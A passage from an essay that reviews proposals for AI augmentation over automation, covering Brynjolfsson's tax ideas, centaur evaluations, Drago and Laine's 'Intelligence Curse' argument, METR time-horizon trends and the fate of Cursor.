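The difference is smaller than it looks, because companies also paid 21% federal tax on their profits. That tax reduced $100 of profit to $79, and a shareholder who then paid 20% kept about $63, the same as the top earner. Other rules do favour capital. Investors can delay the tax until they sell, and heirs never pay it on gains made before they inherited. Wages are also subject to payroll taxes on top of income tax. Brynjolfsson cites research showing that the effective tax rate on labour is much higher than on plant and equipment, which is better evidence of a bias than the two headline rates.

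He proposes taxing the two kinds of business equally, or even favouring wages, for instance by expanding the earned income tax credit, which tops up the income of low-paid American workers. He also wants the government to provide training or reward companies that do. He doesn't want officials to choose which technologies to support, because he doubts they could tell in advance which ones will augment people. In an endnote he admits the distinction between complements and substitutes is clear in theory but "can be trickier in practice".

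Brynjolfsson compares these broad incentives to a carbon tax. But officials can measure carbon and have no similar measure of augmentation, so his tax changes would reward employment instead. An employer would benefit just as much from hiring a reverse centaur, a worker who has to keep up with a machine, as from hiring someone the machine helps.

### Testing people and AI together

Brynjolfsson suggests that researchers replace the Turing Test with benchmarks for AI systems that exceed what people can do alone. Such benchmarks wouldn't be enough to keep people involved. The chess program AlphaZero, one of his own examples of superhuman ability, plays without a human partner.

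Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, correct this by putting the person into the test. They propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together, and argue that these would shift AI development towards augmentation. The project's web page, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, expresses the result as a production function:

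Y = f(K, L)

Here Y is the team's performance, K is the amount of computing it may use, and L is the human time in minutes. Setting L to zero gives the score of the AI alone, and setting K to zero gives the score of the person alone.

Suppose a person scores 50 alone. Model A scores 80 alone and 82 with the person, while model B scores 60 alone and 90 with the person. An ordinary benchmark would rank A first, but a centaur evaluation would rank B first. Such reversals are plausible. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which making an AI system more accurate on its own could make the team worse, because people found it harder to predict when the system would be wrong.

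Cost is the main practical objection, since researchers must recruit and pay people each time they test a model. Kulveit and colleagues suggest cheap automated tests for basic screening, simulated people for early work on collaboration, and real participants for systems close to release. They accept that simulated people probably show less bias and tiredness than real ones.

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark on the idea, *CentaurEval*, and tested 45 experienced programmers and five language models on its coding problems. The models alone solved 0.67% of the problems, the programmers alone 18.89%, and the programmers with AI 31.11%. The models scored low largely because Luo and colleagues kept a type of problem only if a baseline model solved no more than 5% of its versions and each leading model no more than 10%. They also made the problems slow to solve by hand. The benchmark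 therefore shows that people and AI can help each other on some problems, but not how common such problems are in programming.

A centaur evaluation could also reward the kind of AI its designers want to avoid. A third model that scored 95 both alone and with the person would beat A and B, even though the person added nothing. Ranking models by how much the person adds would avoid this, but a developer could then raise a model's rank by making it worse on its own.

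The Stanford Digital Economy Lab recommends reporting separate scores for the person, the AI and the team, along with the improvement from one more minute of human time. Developers would still have to care about that improvement, and a company that wants to cut its wage bill may prefer a model that gains nothing from extra human time.

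## The Intelligence Curse: augmentation as a way to keep people economically relevant

Brynjolfsson says little about why people who lose economic power would also lose political power. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) offer an explanation by comparing AI with oil. They argue that companies and governments will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people once they can rely instead on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Like Brynjolfsson, they favour augmentation, but mainly as a way to gain time.

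### Oil states and their citizens

Drago and Laine argue that governments and large companies look after people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten these institutions' hold on power by voting or revolting. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work gains from good schools and fair courts because they help people earn more, while a government funded by oil can neglect both and still pay its army. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies.

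Drago and Laine expect AI to give every advanced economy the incentives of an oil state. They suggest that one sign of this intelligence curse taking hold would be governments depending on AI companies for revenue about as heavily as oil states depend on oil. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, while corporate taxes provided 11.5% in the average OECD country in 2022.

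One example in "The Intelligence Curse", the Democratic Republic of Congo, is weak. The country is very poor despite having $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals, but untapped minerals earn a government nothing, and the country has also had a long history of war. The paper's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, taken from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, is more useful. The two countries had similar resource income, slightly over $8,000 per person, and each was ruled by a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers share the wealth when they fear for their survival.

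Norway, a stable democracy before it found oil, has a national oil fund worth over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

This is reassuring for established democracies, but Drago and Laine think AI would also weaken people's ability to threaten their rulers. An oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, whom AI and robots could replace, and better surveillance could expose a revolt early. Saudi Arabia also has a reason to develop other industries and the workers for them, because oil, unlike AI, runs out.

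These differences are plausible, but the argument's evidence doesn't cover them, because no state has ever governed without human soldiers and officials. The history of oil supports the weaker conclusion that governments that don't need their people's work tend to treat them well only where the people can make them.

### Pyramid replacement

Drago and Laine picture a large white-collar firm as a pyramid, with many junior employees at the bottom and a few executives at the top. Suppose an AI system does a junior analyst's work faster and better for $10,000 a year. Few firms would dismiss all their analysts at once, but many would hire fewer. When a better system arrives, these firms stop entry-level hiring and cut hiring one level up. Layoffs come later, perhaps when a recession gives managers a reason. AI then takes over middle management, until only the top executives are left. In a few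 firms the board replaces them too, though Drago and Laine admit that this stage is speculative.

"The Intelligence Curse" calls the process "pyramid replacement". Payroll records of young workers are consistent with its first stage but don't yet show the later ones.

A firm that stops hiring juniors will have nobody to promote some years later. Pyramid replacement therefore works only if AI can do senior work well enough before the firm runs short of senior people. Otherwise the firm will have to start hiring juniors again, having lost several years of training.

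### Where augmentation fits in

Drago and Laine propose a programme with three parts: avert catastrophes, diffuse AI and democratize institutions. Averting catastrophes includes work on pandemics, computer security and making AI systems pursue the goals people give them. This part matters to their argument about power because they expect a disaster to persuade governments to centralize control of AI. Democratizing institutions includes campaign finance reform and faster courts.

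Augmentation belongs to diffusion, which means spreading AI and its benefits widely. Their case for it rests on three claims:

- For a period of years, people working with AI will outperform AI alone.
- Prolonging this period is valuable, because it gives politics time to respond and lets more people acquire a stake in the AI economy.
- People can prolong it by choosing which technologies to build.

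Time matters partly because of elections. If a society noticed full automation and went through it within one election cycle, voters would have little chance to influence the result. Drago and Laine compare this with Russia's "shock therapy" in the 1990s, a sudden move to a market economy in which a few oligarchs acquired much of the country's wealth.

*The Intelligence Curse* recommends building fewer "unitary agents", AI systems that plan and carry out a whole project. Developers could instead build tools that do part of the work and leave the rest to a person. Better interfaces, such as augmented-reality glasses and perhaps non-invasive brain-computer links, would let people direct AI faster. Small businesses could tune models to their local knowledge, and individuals could control the data that AI needs for its work.

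"The Intelligence Curse" also calls for AI to be cheap. A system that does a skilled job for $20,000 a year would save a company money, but most people who might want to start a competing business couldn't afford it.

Drago and Laine say that augmentation is not an "infinitely durable fix". In the longer run, they want each person to have an AI system aligned in detail to that person rather than to a company's idea of human values. The system would work in the economy on its owner's behalf and rely on the owner's judgement and taste. The owner would receive the income and pay tax on it, so the state would still have a reason to want prosperous citizens.

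A person's own AI system will earn much only if it offers something that other people's systems can't. If a million people own nearly identical systems, competition will push the price of the work they do down towards the cost of the computing. The owner's knowledge has to distinguish the system from others, but Drago and Laine expect human contributions to become less valuable as AI improves. Without valuable human contributions, the income has to come from owning something scarce, such as data, land or computers.

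### How long people remain useful

In April 2025 Drago and Laine wrote that, on current trends, it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability, and almost nine before it could do the same for year-long tasks. They based this on tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

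Progress has been much faster than Drago and Laine assumed. They cited a trend in which the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours with 50% reliability. At that pace, AI would reach tasks that take a working month, or about 167 hours, after 2.6 more doublings, which would take nine or ten months.

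The horizon is shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* suggests a similar gap for more recent models, with 16 hours or more at 50% and roughly 3 to 4 hours at 80%. If the gap is still about fivefold, a 50% horizon of 27 hours means an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours. On that estimate, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in spring 2028 and year-long ones in mid-2029. Those dates are three to four years after Drago and Laine wrote, rather than seven to nine.

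Errors in the individual horizons would change these dates only a little. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that the doubling time was robust. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 would shift the dates by about four months. A change in the pace itself would matter much more, and Drago and Laine warned that breakthroughs could speed it up.

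They also warned that METR's tasks are clearly defined, and that AI would take longer to master vague work that depends on context. This warning has proved more accurate than the dates they predicted. METR's two-hour tasks are those that would take two hours for a new hire, rather than for someone who already knows the project, and METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

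Data from inside AI companies suggest an even larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours with the companies' own data on real work. It finds that the extrapolated horizon is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

These figures may be low because users leave out essential information, rather than because AI fails at anything longer than a quarter of an hour. If more than a fifth of requests fail for that reason, AI can't reach 80% success however short the task is. But this also supports Drago and Laine's case, since a person can supply the missing information.

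Time horizons measure AI working alone, so they can't show when a person stops adding anything to the AI's work. In chess, this happened about a decade after the first strong centaurs (teams of a human and a computer). In software, AI will probably be able to do long, well-specified projects alone within two years, but people may stay useful for longer at deciding what to build and noticing when a specification is wrong.

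### What became of Cursor

Drago and Laine's main evidence that the market wanted augmentation was Cursor, then the fastest-growing AI start-up. They described its programming tool as putting "the human firmly in the driver's seat". SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November.

*Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the editor still exists, but that the most visible new feature is a window in which programmers manage AI agents. SpaceX says a small team used the product's own agents to rewrite the product in a few weeks, although the company had expected the job to take several months. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes checking the agents' work as the biggest bottleneck. People are still part of production, but they spend more time supervising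 agents and less time writing code with AI help.

The sale also weakens the hope that augmentation will spread ownership, because a large AI developer bought an independent company that had made a successful tool for people. Even before the sale, Cursor depended on other companies' models. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), OpenAI planned to cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, then postponed the cutoff without announcing a new date.

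### Competition between firms

Drago and Laine propose augmentation as a remedy, but their account of pyramid replacement implies that a firm can't choose it out of goodwill for long. They imagine a manager who finds that keeping people involved slows the AI down and worsens the results, and they warn that a firm that keeps its staff anyway will lose to competitors that don't.

The Intelligence Curse argues that better tools can make it profitable to keep people. But competition favours firms that employ a person only while that person adds more value than their wage. Augmentation can therefore delay the point at which firms want to replace people, but it can't protect anyone's job after that. Because the last part of a task is expensive to automate, people may stay worth employing for longer, though mostly in smaller numbers.

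Drago and Laine add that AI companies have less reason to automate tasks that people already do cheaply and well. That is true of any one task, but the incentive to automate work as a whole is much larger. They cite an estimate from Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, that American wages total about $18 trillion a year.

### Tools that learn the job

An AI assistant can also collect the data used to train a system that later replaces the person it assists. Drago and Laine think vaguely defined, context-rich work will resist automation partly because good training data for it are hard to collect. But a tool that helps with such work every day can record which documents a person consults, which drafts they reject and how they correct mistakes.

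This is why Drago and Laine want people to own their data and run models that don't send it to a large AI company. That could work well for a self-employed architect. But most people work for an employer, who usually controls the records. Like the factory that trained software on its technician's records, the employer could then pay less for the same knowledge.

Drago and Laine later founded Workshop Labs to build AI for individual users. Thinking Machines, an AI company led by Mira Murati, has since acquired it. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* cites their essay and makes a similar case for AI that people can shape for themselves. The company accepts that AI needs no human participation in chess or mathematics, where the goal is fixed and no knowledge is hidden, but argues that most other work depends on knowledge that people keep producing as they do the job. Its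 example is Toyota, which in 2014 put expert craftsmen back on its automated production line so they could keep developing their skills.

Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. It is not the strongest model available, but the company is betting that businesses would rather have one they can customize, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Customizable models would spread control of AI among many companies, but not necessarily among their workers. A restaurant that tunes a model to its chef's recipes needs the chef less if the menu never changes, but if customers' tastes change every season, it still needs someone who can cook and notice what they leave on the plate. The worker's position therefore depends on both who owns the model and how quickly its knowledge goes out of date.

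### Whether anyone can steer technology

Mechanize's founders reject the idea that people can choose augmentation over automation. They argue that nobody can steer technology for long, because someone will build full automation if it is possible and profitable. They have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives.

Drago and Laine answer with "differential technological development", the idea that people can't decide which technologies are possible but can decide which to build first. They point out that technology has changed who holds power before. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have bronze weapons and dominate. Iron later made it possible to arm many ordinary people, and power became less concentrated. This is good evidence that technology affects the distribution of power, but nobody developed iron to spread power. The same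 is true of personal computers, another of their examples, which people bought because they were useful.

The Intelligence Curse also draws on research arguing that states have to adopt forms of society that can survive competition with other states. That research supports the position of Mechanize's founders at least as much as it supports The Intelligence Curse.

Both sides accept that AI could eventually do every task. Drago and Laine need only show that people can influence the order and timing of automation. Governments can speed up a chosen technology, as the United States did with Covid vaccines in Operation Warp Speed, which Drago and Laine take as their model for defensive technologies. But speeding up augmentation doesn't slow automation, and better models help both.

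Tools that help people make use of each new model are far more useful than a single improvement in how they work with today's models, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a person with AI can complete projects eight times as long as AI can complete alone. If the length AI can handle alone doubles every 3.6 months while the length they can handle together stays the same, AI catches up in about 11 months. An interface that doubles what they can do together delays this by only 3.6 months. But if better AI also makes the person more productive, so that the length they can handle together doubles every 3.6 months too, AI alone never catches up.

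### Sharing the wealth instead

To protect people from losing their income, governments could share the proceeds of AI directly. Drago and Laine doubt that they will, because public budgets are tight and a country that taxes AI heavily to pay for a basic income might fall behind others. They also cite the book *The Great Leveler*, which argues that large reductions in inequality have come from war, revolution, state collapse and plague rather than from deliberate policy.

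Norway's oil fund is a partial counterexample. It gave the public a claim on new wealth as it appeared, without taking anyone's existing fortune, and AI profits would also be largely new. Drago and Laine suggest a similar fund with stakes in highly automated companies. They don't want to rely on it alone because, like Brynjolfsson, they doubt that people without economic leverage could defend it. But private savings and personal AI systems have the same weakness, since they also depend on the government continuing to respect its citizens' property.

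A few more years of wages would also give most people little capital of their own. Someone who earns $60,000 and saves a tenth of it for five years has $30,000, which yields $1,500 a year at a 5% return. At the same return, a fund as large as Norway's, with $300,000 per person, would yield $15,000 per person each year. Rapid growth could raise both returns, but people who started with more capital would gain the most from private savings.

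Augmentation might even widen the gap between workers, since Drago and Laine concede that it could raise the rewards for exceptional talent. They argue that states would still invest in people even if only a small fraction remained useful, but a state might instead look for the most gifted children and neglect the rest. Drago and Laine therefore expect redistribution to become more important during augmentation. Voters are also in the best position to demand it then, because employers and governments still need their work.
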